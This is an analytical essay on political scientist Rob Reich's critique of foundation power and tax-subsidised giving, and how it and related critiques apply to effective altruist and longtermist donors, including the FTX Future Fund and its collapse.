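# Rob Reich's critique of big philanthropy and its application to longtermist giving

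## Reich's case against and for large foundations, 2013 to 2018

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University (not Robert Reich, the former US labor secretary), studies the place of philanthropy in a democracy. In a 2013 essay for Boston Review, and at greater length in his book *Just Giving* (2018), he argued that big philanthropy, or giving large enough to influence public life, is a form of power that citizens ought to scrutinise. But he thinks large donors can earn a place in a democracy, in large part through what they do for the long term.

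Big philanthropy in the United States usually operates through private foundations. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one donor or family, has a board the donor can choose, and must pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year. A donor-advised fund is a simpler alternative. The donor gives to an account at a public charity, takes the tax benefit immediately, and recommends grants later, with no required annual payout.

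Reich's argument has since become part of a dispute about two newer ideas. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. The two overlap a good deal. In *The moral value of the far future* (2014), the charity evaluator GiveWell described a popular view among effective altruists that most of the people whom giving can help are not yet born. Reich commented on effective altruists directly in 2015, but he had already built his case around foundations in general.

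### No voters, no customers

Reich began the 2013 essay by quoting Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, who called the perpetual charitable foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody" and wondered why people did not regard such foundations as "total scandals". Reich broke this question into parts.

Large foundations answer to neither voters nor customers. Citizens can vote out a public official whose education policy they dislike, but they had no such recourse against the Gates Foundation, which made $3.4 billion in grants in 2011, many of them meant to change how American schools work. The education historian Diane Ravitch called Bill Gates the nation's unelected school superintendent. A company that makes things nobody wants will eventually close, but a foundation sells nothing, and the organisations it deals with want its money. Reich observed that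 people who take jobs at foundations are surprised by how much others flatter them. Grantees who might know that a programme is failing have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Disclosure could make up for some of this, but American law requires little of it. A foundation must meet its payout requirement, which its running costs count toward, and file an annual tax form listing its assets, trustees and salaries. It doesn't have to explain its strategy, evaluate its grants or publish any evaluations it does. Reich noted in Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2018 that fewer than one in ten foundations had a website. His extreme example was a Bermuda foundation of the hedge fund manager James Simons, which held an estimated $8 billion and had no public presence until leaked documents revealed it.

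Reich's remaining complaints concern who controls a foundation and for how long. Donors may fill the board with relatives and friends. In 2013 the Gates Foundation's board consisted of Bill and Melinda Gates, Bill's father and Warren Buffett. Donors may also fix a foundation's purpose permanently, so that trustees keep carrying out the wishes of someone long dead. Americans once found this alarming. Reich recalled that Louis Brandeis, the future Supreme Court justice, told a Senate committee in 1916 that the Rockefeller Foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations". He also recalled that in 1925 the regents of the University of Wisconsin barred the university from taking foundation money.

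### What the public pays

Reich used a story from Mark Dowie's book *American Foundations* (2002) to answer the objection that people may do as they like with their own money. In a meeting at one of his foundations, the financier George Soros reportedly ended an argument over grants by saying, "This is my money. We will do it my way." A junior employee pointed out that about half of it would have gone to the Treasury if Soros had not put it in the foundation, and Dowie reported that the employee did not stay in the job long.

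A tax subsidy for giving is the revenue the public gives up when donors deduct gifts from taxable income or avoid capital gains tax on them. Reich put the cost of charitable subsidies to the Treasury at $53.7 billion for 2011. He argued that donors are already free to give, and that the subsidy pays them to exercise that freedom.

The charitable deduction also gives larger subsidies to donors in higher tax brackets. In Reich's example, which uses 2017 rates, two people each give $1,000 to the same food bank. The gift costs the donor on a median income, who is in the 15 percent bracket, $850. It costs the donor in the top bracket, at 39 percent, $610. People who take the standard deduction, roughly 90 percent of taxpayers after the 2017 tax reform, got no subsidy, though since 2026 they have been able to deduct a small amount of cash giving.

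Shares that have risen in value do better still, because the donor also avoids tax on the gain. As an illustration, take a donor with an income of $5 million who gives her own foundation $1 million of publicly traded stock that cost her almost nothing. The federal rules for 2026, as the tax law of July 2025 left them, work out as follows:

- She can deduct gifts of stock to a private foundation up to 20 percent of her income, which here is exactly $1 million. (For a public charity or a donor-advised fund the limit is 30 percent.)
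- The first 0.5 percent of income that she gives, $25,000, earns no deduction. The other $975,000 saves her 35 cents on the dollar, slightly less than the top rate of 37 percent. That comes to about $341,000.
- Had she sold the shares, she would have owed 23.8 percent of the gain, or $238,000.

She saves about $579,000 in all, so a gift of $1 million leaves her about $421,000 worse off than if she had sold the shares and kept the proceeds. If she would otherwise have sold them, the public loses the same $579,000 in tax, and the junior employee's "about half" was a fair estimate. If she would have held them until she died, her heirs could have sold them without paying income tax on that gain, so the public loses only the $341,000 in income tax.

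Reich would replace the deduction with a flat tax credit. He suggested 25 percent of any donation, up to a total credit of perhaps $1,000 a year. Donors could give more, but without a subsidy. The woman in the example would get $1,000 instead of $341,000, although Congress would have to deal with her untaxed gain separately. Reich argued that the best reason to subsidise giving is to strengthen citizens' voices in civil society, and that a subsidy with this purpose should not be larger for the rich. The historian Stanley Katz, in HistPhil's *Book Forum on Reich's Just Giving* (2018), agreed that the existing arrangement favours the rich. He was less sure that Reich should identify philanthropy so closely with foundations. Reich's own figures give this doubt some support, since living individuals supplied 70 percent of American giving in 2017.

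Tax reform would not settle the matter. Reich himself said that Bill Gates would still have far more influence over civil society than he would, even with the same tax credit for everyone or no credit at all. Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, had pressed this point against Reich in *Money, Power, and Constraint*, his contribution to Boston Review's 2013 forum. Kramer argued that Reich's real worry was wealth. Rich individuals can spend just as much on influencing policy as foundations can, need not disclose it, and may lobby in ways the law forbids to foundations. They also receive public subsidies through low taxes on capital gains.

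Kramer also denied that foundations are unaccountable. He defined accountability as vulnerability to other people's opinions and potential control, and wrote that formal oversight is only one source of it. Federal judges, for example, don't face voters, but they care about their reputations and worry about what legislators might do. He considered foundations less protected than judges, since Congress can rewrite the rules that govern them and the tax authorities can investigate them.

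This weakens Posner's claim that foundations are "answerable to nobody", but it is less clear that it helps foundations. Kramer's evidence that they feel watched includes the common complaint that they tiptoe around politically sensitive subjects, so the pressure he described mostly makes them careful and does little to make them responsive to the people their grants affect. A careful foundation is also of little use to Reich's defence of the institution. The comparison with private wealth is harder to dismiss. By 2018 Reich was himself complaining that Mark Zuckerberg and others had set up limited liability companies for their giving, partly to avoid the disclosure that the law requires of foundations. Stricter rules for foundations could lead more donors to do the same.

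### Pluralism and discovery

Reich thought a democratic society starting from scratch might want something like foundations, but not to relieve poverty, the reason most people would give. Foundations do little for the poor. Hilary Pearson's review of his book (*Book Review*, The Philanthropist, 2019) cites a finding he relied on, that at most a third of American charity goes to the needs of poor people. And if relieving poverty were the only justification for foundations, a just society would have no use for them.

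His pluralism argument starts from public goods, such as clean air or a well-lit harbour, which people can enjoy whether or not they pay. Businesses supply too few of these because they cannot charge for them. Governments can supply them, but elected politicians tend to fund what majorities want, at about the level the median voter prefers. A good that only a minority values, such as avant-garde art, then gets money from neither businesses nor governments. Foundations can fund it because they don't have to please customers or voters. A wider variety of donors funds a wider variety of goods, so the government is less able to decide alone what counts as a public benefit.

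Reich saw two weaknesses in this. Ordinary donors giving to ordinary charities might produce enough variety without foundations, and the variety that foundations add will reflect the tastes of rich people. The result is plutocratic because it gives people public influence in proportion to their wealth, and he saw no way around that. In 2013 he suggested only that a plutocratic check on government orthodoxy might be better than none. That is a rather weak defence, and he did not base his case on it.

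Reich put more weight on the discovery argument. A democracy may agree on an aim, such as better schooling or lower carbon emissions, without knowing how to achieve it. Reasonable people disagree about the means, and conditions keep changing, so somebody has to keep experimenting. Most real experiments fail. Politicians who spend public money on failures risk losing their seats, and company managers have to show results to investors. A foundation with an endowment can survive failures and wait decades for an answer. Its lack of accountability, which looked like a vice, makes this possible. Since donors differ, they will also try different approaches, which improves the odds that one works.

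Even the largest foundations are small next to governments and markets, so on Reich's account a foundation succeeds when the state or private firms take over what it has tested. He wrote of a project that "auditions" for public adoption. His model was Andrew Carnegie's library programme. Carnegie paid for buildings on the condition that towns contribute some public money, usually 10 percent a year, and between 1911 and 1917 he helped create more than 1,500 libraries. The programme ended soon afterwards, but by then people wanted libraries enough to demand that local government pay for them.

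The democratic case for foundations depends mostly on this last step, because a private donor chooses what to test but the public decides what to make permanent. The case is weaker when the adopter is a firm. Reich counted microlending among the successes because commercial banks took it up after the Ford Foundation had backed the Grameen Bank, but a bank's decision to enter a market is not made by the public.

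Reich proposed a minimum size for foundations, perhaps $10 million or $50 million, because small ones lack the staff and money for serious experiments. He doubted that anyone could justify perpetual foundations and thought a life of 100 years more than adequate. He also suggested that foundations might publish a statement of their long-term impact and submit voluntarily to review by experts or grantees. He was sceptical that existing foundations run serious experiments. He cited Edwin Embree, a foundation leader who complained in 1949 of "Timid Billions", and Gara LaMarche, who after 15 years at two of the world's largest foundations found them averse to risk. If the critics are right, Reich wrote, so much the worse for foundations. He was offering a standard for judging foundations and left open how many would meet it.

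The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings thought the standard itself was too favorable to foundations. In *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, her contribution to Boston Review's 2013 forum, she accepted that pluralism and discovery matter but asked why the public should pay the very rich to provide them. The public could instead withdraw the tax incentives for foundations and put the money into a contest open to anyone, with awards of $10 million or $50 million and winners chosen by jury or lottery. She suspected that people who resist this idea assume the rich are better at spending money for the public good, an assumption she found more troubling than the inequality itself. She also doubted that governments neglect the opinions of the wealthy so badly that private donors need to correct for it.

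Against the subsidy her objection seems to me*

et* with no good answer in the 2013 essay, and the flat credit that Reich proposed in 2018 goes most of the way to granting it. It has less force against money that donors give without public help. Her contest might also struggle with long projects, since its budget would depend on the same legislators whose impatience Reich was trying to get around.

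### Future generations

In the book's fifth chapter, "Philanthropy in Time", Reich gives foundations a further task. The chapter grew out of his work with the political theorist Chiara Cordelli, including their chapter on philanthropy and intergenerational justice in *Institutions for Future Generations* (González-Ricoy and Gosseries 2016). Cordelli and Reich started from the philosopher John Rawls's "just savings principle", which holds that each generation owes its successors enough to keep just institutions going. It does not owe them ever-growing wealth, and it need not ruin itself for a future utopia.

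Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, summarises what the 2016 chapter says foundations would contribute under the headings of social capital, disaster preparedness and social innovation. Social capital comes from the associations in which people learn to cooperate, and these need money that does not depend on the government of the day. Social innovation is the discovery argument again, now offered as a remedy for what Reich called "presentism", the bias of democracies toward people who are alive and voting.

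Cordelli and Reich wanted research into unlikely disasters of great magnitude, and ways to limit the damage. They allowed that the state might prepare for general disasters but thought private money was needed as a hedge against more obscure ones. Reich keeps this point in the book. In *Foundations as Purveyors of Intergenerational Justice?* (2018), the Canadian researcher Kristen Pue cites the page where he considers saving for something like a meteor strike that would "regress society to a burdened state", that is, leave it unable to sustain just institutions. Pue takes him to be recommending that foundations support research on existential risks, because others are likely to underinvest in it. So Reich had accepted one of the central causes of longtermist donors before he argued with many of them. His reason was narrower than theirs often is, because it rests on preserving just institutions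 and not on the number of people who might one day live.

The chapter also sets limits. Donors should give without conditions and should not expect a foundation to preserve their legacy. Foundations should pass the money on to organisations that sustain civil society. The public should subsidise such transfers only up to the amount needed to preserve social capital and insure against exceptional events. Pue found the requirement about civil society "extremely vague", and nobody has said how a government would calculate the threshold for ending the subsidy. The lack of a clear threshold matters a good deal for catastrophes, because a sufficiently frightening risk could justify almost any level of saving.

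Lechterman raised a different objection. He granted that charitable money set aside for the future may do all that Cordelli and Reich hoped, but said it still imposes the judgement of dead people on the living, who cannot answer back. He thought this objectionable to the extent that donors cannot judge conditions far from their own time. Reich's 100-year limit and his ban on conditions on gifts partly address this. Lechterman would also keep such gifts, but he wanted the law to stop old instructions from binding people once the beliefs behind them have proved false.

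## First arguments with effective altruists, 2015 to 2020

Reich was on the board of GiveWell when he first criticized effective altruists in 2015. GiveWell's recommendations guide much of the movement's giving to the global poor, and Reich told the journalist Marc Gunther that it did the best job of rigorously evaluating charities that reduce suffering. But Gunther also reported in *What's not to like about Effective Altruism?* that Reich had criticized effective altruists as "unabashed technocrats". Reich wrote this in a Boston Review response to an essay by Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of the movement.

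### Choosing democracy from scratch

Reich asked whether effective altruists designing a society's political arrangements from scratch would choose democracy over rule by experts, and whether they would see any value in it apart from its results. "I suspect the answer is no," he wrote. In a similar question in 2013, he had taken democracy as given and asked whether one starting afresh would want foundations.

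If a panel of experts could reliably give people longer and healthier lives than any elected government would, someone who judges institutions only by how well people's lives go should prefer the panel, while someone who thinks citizens have a right to an equal say may refuse it, even if people would be less healthy as a result. Reich told Gunther that extreme poverty has political causes, which effective altruists mostly ignored, and that people want "to feel agency in organizing their own lives". Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist who also responded to Singer, complained that a movement against poverty had excluded poor people. The economist Glen Weyl made a broader version of the charge in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), where he found extreme forms of technocratic thinking in effective altruism and in work on AI alignment.

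Singer replied to Reich in a few sentences at the end of the Boston Review forum. He wrote that it was no accident that Jeremy Bentham and his utilitarian followers had led the movement for democratic reform in Britain, because democracy helps align a government's interests with those of the people it governs. He said he did not know how many effective altruists thought democracy valuable in itself, but that most likely some did and some did not.

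This is a fair answer to which system they would choose. Rulers who answer to nobody tend to govern for their own benefit, which can give someone who cares only about results a strong reason to prefer elections to even a very clever panel. Reich was probably too quick to assume that effective altruists would pick the experts. But Singer more or less conceded Reich's point about whether democracy has independent value. If elections are only a means, one may set them aside wherever something else works better. John Stuart Mill, Bentham's most famous follower, wanted to extend the vote widely but also to give the educated extra votes.

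Bentham's argument that unaccountable rulers drift toward their own interests also seems to apply to large donors, who are unaccountable too. An effective altruist could answer that measuring results disciplines donors, whereas kings had no such check. Measurement should catch incompetence, but it helps less against self-interest or mistakes about what matters, because the donor chooses what to measure and the people receiving the help cannot dismiss him.

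### Who decides

Several of Singer's other critics, including the economists Angus Deaton and Daron Acemoglu, feared that effective altruists would treat the symptoms of poverty and neglect the political reforms that could end it. Singer replied that effective altruists would work for reform if it had the higher expected value, so their movement "cannot be refuted by evidence that some other strategy will be more effective". Ben Kuhn, an effective altruist, called this move "the slippery utilitarian". He had a point, because effective altruists could still misjudge the evidence about which strategy works best, even if no such evidence could refute their principle.

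The philosopher Brian Berkey argued in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017) that no version of the complaint that effective altruists neglect institutional reform is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. If critics mean that reform would do more good, effective altruists can agree and fund it, and Berkey allowed that they might all have to spend most of their time and money that way. If critics mean that people should pursue reform even when it will almost certainly fail and direct aid would certainly help, Berkey found the claim hard to believe. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he compared the critics' position to expecting a battlefield doctor to protest against the war when he could be treating a wounded soldier.

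Berkey also observed that effective altruists already support work on existential risks, which is unlikely to succeed but would do enormous good if it did, so they have no principled reason to reject long-shot political reform. He pointed out a drawback that critics had overlooked. Reform takes so long that moving money into it would often mean passing over people who are poor now to help different people later.

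This seems right as a defence of what effective altruists may fund. But Berkey treated institutional change as one more thing a donor might fund. The donor still chooses between bed nets and a campaign for land reform, so the defence doesn't answer Reich's worry about who decides. Saunders-Hastings later stated that worry without reference to any donor's aims in the Prindle Institute's *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), asking what "the appropriate distribution of control in public life" would be in a democracy.

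Theodore Lechterman's main objection concerned donors' control over recipients. In *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020), he first raised the older complaint that aid treats symptoms. Free health services from abroad can relieve a government of pressure to provide its own, and GiveWell had admitted to having "little sense of how important a concern this is" for the Against Malaria Foundation, one of its top charities. He then drew on philosophers who define freedom as not being in another person's power. By this definition, a slave whose kindly owner never interferes is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time. Lechterman thought aid put recipients in a relationship of this kind, which he called domination, because donors decide what to provide and for how long, and may withdraw it when the next evaluation favours another programme.

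He distinguished domination from subordination, which means treating some people as inherently less wise or less worthy than others. He argued that donors subordinate a community when their money alone lets them impose their priorities on it. He thought this was more insulting if the rich owe the poor compensation for past injustice, because people paying a debt should not attach conditions.

Lechterman's evidence that poor people share these concerns is weaker than he suggested. He cited a survey of 60,000 people in 50 countries in which those in severe want complained more of powerlessness and humiliation than of physical pain. He took this to show that many would accept a shorter life to escape domination. But some of the resentment was toward local authorities, and complaining of humiliation doesn't show that someone would give up years of life to avoid it. Saunders-Hastings, herself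 a critic of donors, had granted in 2015 that health charities of the kind effective altruists favour rarely force a choice between welfare and respect for recipients' wishes.

Lechterman was more persuasive about political advocacy, which critics had urged effective altruists to take up. His example was American school reform, where the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations spent nearly two decades promoting competition and performance-based evaluation in public schools. Surveys showed that ordinary people were much less keen on market-style reforms than the wealthy were, but opponents had far less money than the foundations. Lechterman compared using wealth this way to shouting down one's opponents at a town meeting. This problem becomes more serious as effective altruists fund more reform, as Berkey had argued they could.

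He suggested some remedies, none of which he thought fully satisfying:

- Donors could treat aid programmes as temporary demonstrations and hand them to local authorities if residents approved. This borrows the public audition from Reich's discovery argument and makes residents' approval an explicit part of it.
- They could pay for poor people to organise and speak for themselves, though foreign money can discredit a local movement and local elites can capture it.
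- They could limit their own advocacy to countering other powerful interests, such as tobacco companies marketing in poor countries.

Lechterman noted that effective altruists generally give future people the same weight as present ones. He thought this should lead them to favour building good institutions, which tend to sustain themselves and could spare billions of people from being born into poverty. Counting future people equally also makes his remedies harder to apply, since people who do not yet exist can neither organise nor approve a pilot programme.

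### Yachts, lives and Congress

*Just Giving* brought Reich a new set of opponents. Julia Galef debated him on her podcast, Rationally Speaking, about whether gifts should be tax-deductible, the conditions donors attach to them, and whether philanthropists have too much power. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many effective altruists among its readers, answered a group of critics in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019). He used Reich as a foil, although he had not yet read *Just Giving*.

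Alexander worried mainly that criticism would discourage donors. Mark Zuckerberg got far more abuse for giving $100 million to schools in Newark than for buying a $59 million estate at Lake Tahoe. If billionaires learn from this that buying yachts draws less criticism than giving to charity, they will buy yachts. Alexander estimated that the Gates Foundation might have saved ten million lives, so scaring off even one future donor of that kind would do more harm than any good the critics could hope to achieve.

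Alexander offered no evidence that criticism scares donors off. He classified about 25 top Twitter posts on each of several gifts and found 19 hostile ones about Zuckerberg's and 15 friendly ones about Gates's work on malaria, which shows only that the criticism exists. Gates had been hearing it for years and kept giving. Alexander also wanted people to push donors who support rich universities to think harder, so he evidently believed that some criticism improves giving.

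His comparison with government is stronger. He argued that critics who want to tax big philanthropy should consider where the money would go. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had funded help for people jailed because they could not afford bail, while American governments were spending about $100 billion a year on the penal system, including prisons. He calculated that about 25 percent of billionaires' giving went to global health and development, compared with 0.9 percent of the federal budget.

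This argument is about the government's priorities, whereas Reich asked who should set them. The first reader to comment on the post separated the two questions by suggesting that the state tax the wealthy and give the money to all citizens as vouchers that could be spent only on charities, so none of it would go to prisons. Another reader predicted that malaria and animal welfare would lose out to the United Way and Christian missions. He may well have been right, but then the case for billionaire philanthropy depends on billionaires choosing better than everyone else, which is much closer to what Reich meant by technocracy.

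Alexander also thought the critics exaggerated donors' power. Billionaires gave away about $10 billion a year, while the federal government spent $4 trillion, 400 times as much. The ratio was similar in 2024, when the 50 largest donors gave $16 billion and the federal budget was almost $7 trillion, according to *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But Alexander had argued earlier that a single $600 million pledge from the Hewlett Foundation was nearly twice the annual federal spending aimed mainly at climate change. The pledge covered five years, so the annual amount was about a third of the federal figure. A donor whose giving is tiny compared with the whole federal budget can still provide a large share of the money in a neglected field, and effective altruists look for such fields.

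On democracy, Alexander pointed out that 19 percent of Americans approved of Congress, compared with 24 percent for Zuckerberg and 76 percent for Bill Gates. But voters can replace members of Congress, and they could not have replaced Zuckerberg however unpopular he became. Alexander's better argument was that if citizens use the democratic process to pass tax laws that favour philanthropy, the result represents their will. The same reasoning would justify them in passing Reich's tax credit.

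Alexander added that private money had rescued useful work from bad government decisions. The heiress Katharine McCormick funded the research behind the contraceptive pill. After President Bush restricted federal funding for stem cell research in 2001, the billionaire Eli Broad gave $25 million to it. These cases illustrate Reich's own pluralism argument well, and Alexander, who had quoted that argument, said he was now "confused about to what degree Reich and I disagree at all". One of Alexander's favourite cases also fits Reich's idea of an audition. Moskovitz and Tuna funded a California ballot measure against confining farm animals in tiny cages, but it was the voters who passed it, though Lechterman's concern about who can afford a campaign would still apply.

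### What if philanthropists were authors?

Alexander then read *Just Giving* and published *Book Review: Just Giving* (2020). The first half is largely Reich's sentences with "charity" changed to "books". In this version, authors exercise unaccountable power, are richer than average, receive tax breaks, and hope to influence people long after they die. The parody ends by proposing a ban on books of fewer than 150 pages, mocking Reich's minimum size for foundations.

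Out of character, Alexander wrote that nothing in the book was wrong and that he agreed with its conclusion about pluralism and experiment. But he objected that Reich kept hinting at something sinister on grounds that would condemn almost any productive activity.

The analogy fails because deducting a business expense is not a subsidy in the way that deducting a gift is. An author who earns $2,000 from a book and pays an editor $500 has made $1,500, so deducting the fee means she is taxed on what she actually earned. A donor who gives away $1 million has not spent it to earn a living. Authors may also claim a deduction of up to 20 percent of their business income, which is a real tax break, but it is open to most unincorporated businesses and, contrary to the parody, does not require them to itemise.

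Books and philanthropy differ more in how they work than in scale, since a few books have changed more lives than most foundations have. Reich replied in the comments that anyone who doubted the difference should offer a charity some writing, then offer it money, and see which got a return call. His book gives the example of residents who pay their police department to station an officer on their block, which they could not achieve by writing a book. Readers can also put a book down, but pupils have to live with whatever a foundation persuades their school district to try. Alexander conceded a related point, that the law can enforce a dead donor's instructions whether or not anyone still agrees with them, while a dead author has influence only as long as living people choose to read him.

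The parody works against some of Reich's vocabulary. Most things people do in a free country are "unaccountable" in the sense that nobody can vote them out, so the word alone does not show that anything is wrong. Reich also needs to claim that money gives donors power over people who never agreed to it, and he made that claim plainly in the comments.

Reich also suspected that Alexander's real objection was more basic. "Perhaps you think democracy has no special status at all," he wrote, repeating his question from 2015. A reader called blacktrance asked what a citizen loses when a donor takes a deduction. Reich answered that citizens have standing to influence how the government spends tax money, but not how another person gives. Blacktrance replied that one vote almost never changes anything and that he would have a better chance of persuading a philanthropist. That may be true for someone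 who argues on a blog that rich donors read, but most people have no such audience.

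## Longtermist donors and the collapse of FTX, 2021 to 2024

By early 2022, most people seeking money for longtermist work had to persuade someone spending one of two fortunes. One belonged to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who gave mainly through Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Rhys Lindmark roughly estimated in *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* that Open Philanthropy supplied 60 percent of all effective altruist funding, including money for global health. The other fortune belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He said he had gone into finance to "earn to give", meaning to make as much money as he could and donate it.

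William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, had steered Bankman-Fried, then a student, toward this plan. In his May 2022 essay *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had about $14 billion to draw on. MacAskill wrote that he had once wondered whether Moskovitz and Tuna were flukes, and that the success of FTX made him expect more donors on that scale. He added that total funding could fall a lot if FTX crashed.

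### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for longtermist giving was the Future Fund, part of the FTX Foundation. At its launch in February 2022, the fund said it would give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give away $1 billion. It named a team of four, including MacAskill and the chief executive, Nick Beckstead. Reich had complained that the Gates Foundation's board was equally small, but that foundation had a large staff. Beckstead said in May that about five people worked at the FTX Foundation and that they were still deciding how to structure Bankman-Fried's projects.

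The fund listed many of its grants online, but its legal status was harder to establish. The University of California, Irvine complained in a comment under the launch announcement that it had been unable to confirm the FTX Foundation's charitable status, which state law and its own policy required it to do.

The fund called its first year a series of "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give money away. This sounds like Reich's discovery argument, except that the fund would judge the results itself. The most original test was regranting, in which the fund offered independent part-time grantmakers budgets that were typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars each (*The Future Fund's Regranting Program*). It began with 21 people the fund had invited, and by June there were more than 100. Staff screened their choices mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within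 72 hours.

MacAskill saw regranting as a partial answer to his worry that people would come to believe whatever helped them get funding. It did spread decisions about one man's fortune among more people, but less than one might expect from the number of regrantors. In its first public update, the FTX Future Fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regrantors had made 168 of these, worth $31 million. An open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, produced another 69, worth $27 million. The remaining 25 were the staff's own picks and were worth $73 million, more than half the total. The fund did not publish a list of regrantors, partly to spare them a flood of requests, so an outsider with a good idea could not easily find out whom to ask.

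The largest category, at $34 million, was effective altruism itself. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that this included $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, and $15 million for Longview, a grantmaker that listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. People with such ties to an organisation may have good reasons to fund it, because they know it well, but they are poorly placed to turn it down.

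Kahn also reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. That is close to the sum of the fund's June total and the $25 million of grants it then expected to make soon, which is $157 million. In November, Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported a larger total of $190 million in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*. Their figure is compatible with Kahn's because it is later and covers the whole FTX Foundation, together with related nonprofits funded mostly by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* attributed more than $190 million to the Future Fund alone, which is probably a mistake.

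Some awards were also not paid in full. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had received only a third of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation when FTX failed. The Future Fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research publisher, whose trustees turned the money down after their own checks.

Inside Philanthropy wrote, without giving a source, that the fund was expected to supply as much as 40 percent of effective altruists' longtermist grants in 2022. The estimate is plausible, because MacAskill had guessed that the fund might give $300 million that year, about 30 percent of all effective altruist money, and its share of longtermist money alone would have been higher. *What Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall means for effective altruism* (2022) also gives a figure of nearly 40 percent, but for the share of all effective altruist spending that went to reducing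 existential risk that year. In 2015, nearly all the spending had gone to global development.

### Fraud and unaccountable giving

In November 2022 FTX customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars that the exchange did not have. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

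MacAskill responded on Twitter that Bankman-Fried had enjoyed goodwill because of his association with effective altruism, and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." He also said that anyone who misused customers' money had abandoned the movement's principles, and he pointed to passages in his own work that warn against doing harm for a greater good. In *A personal statement on FTX*, he conceded that he had probably been wrong to consider worries about people misusing the movement's ideas "speculative and unlikely". Moskovitz thought the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it.

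It seems mostly right to answer the critique of big philanthropy by saying that FTX was a fraud, and that fraud is a different wrong from unaccountable giving. Bankman-Fried would have wronged his customers just as much if he had spent their money on himself. Better reporting by his foundation would not have exposed him, because the deposits were disappearing through the exchange and Alameda Research, his trading firm. But if FTX had been honest and solvent, the Future Fund might have reached $1 billion a year with a handful of people in charge, and Reich's questions about the Gates Foundation would have applied to it more strongly. The fraud is therefore poor evidence for Reich's argument, which never depended on donors being dishonest.

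Donor power may still have helped the fraud last. *What Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall means for effective altruism* reports that two people said their friends had discussed unethical behaviour by Bankman-Fried well before the collapse, including murky dealings between his companies. Many of those interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared a backlash. This fits Reich's point about grantees who keep quiet, but it is only suggestive, because Bankman-Fried also fooled professional investors, who had their own money at stake and no grants to lose.

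The collapse also exposed the risk of giving without an endowment, which Reich's discovery argument assumes a foundation has. According to Inside Philanthropy, when Bankman-Fried was asked in October 2022 whether he had set one up, he called his giving "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was not liquid enough. The Future Fund lasted about nine months. Even an honest donor could abandon grantees just as suddenly if their wealth consisted of shares in one volatile company. In that respect, the fund was less suited to supporting long experiments than the foundations Reich had called timid.

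Rob Reich does not seem to have published anything about FTX. The former labor secretary Robert Reich, a different person, wrote the widely read attack on effective altruism that followed the collapse, *A grotesque distortion of philanthropy*. He argued that MacAskill's advice to seek a fortune and give it away ignores the harm people may do while getting rich. He also thought that working among people who care only about money would wear down a young person's charitable impulses, and he asked whether giving by the very rich was "just a cover for their greed".

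Robert Reich criticized how donors make their money, while Rob Reich criticized the influence they gain by giving it away. Rob Reich's argument would apply equally to a donor who had earned every dollar honestly. The two men overlap on tax and inequality but recommend different things. Someone persuaded by Robert Reich might discourage graduates from working at hedge funds, but that would not change the law governing foundations.

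### Deciding about everyone's risks

Other writers did apply arguments like Rob Reich's to longtermist donors. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had begun before the Future Fund existed, arguing in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, like-minded group should not decide how humanity handles risks that everyone bears. Both worked on existential risk themselves, so nobody could fairly accuse them of indifference to it. Their worry about who decides was much the same as Reich's, though they started from the study of risk and he started from the law and politics of giving.

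Cremer and Kemp's argument is strongest when a precaution carries dangers of its own. A donor who pays for research on dangerous pathogens, or campaigns for a policy that would slow down a useful technology, is choosing which risks other people will run, whereas one who pays astronomers to look for asteroids imposes very little on anyone. Reich had welcomed private money for research into unlikely disasters. Their argument is compatible with that, since donors could pay for the research without also deciding what society should do about the results.

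Gwilym David Blunt, in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, objected to donors' power even when they use it well. In his example, which resembles Lechterman's kindly slave-owner, a billionaire offers readers a far better life if they become his slaves. Blunt would refuse, because a right that depends on someone else's goodwill is really a privilege. He drew on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom and did not mention Reich.

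Blunt's conclusion is harsher than Reich's. Reich would tolerate a foundation's lack of accountability if the foundation produced useful discoveries. Blunt thought power over how people live needs constraints, even if they make it less effective. He granted that the Gates Foundation had been more farsighted about pandemics than governments, but did not think this excused its freedom from control.

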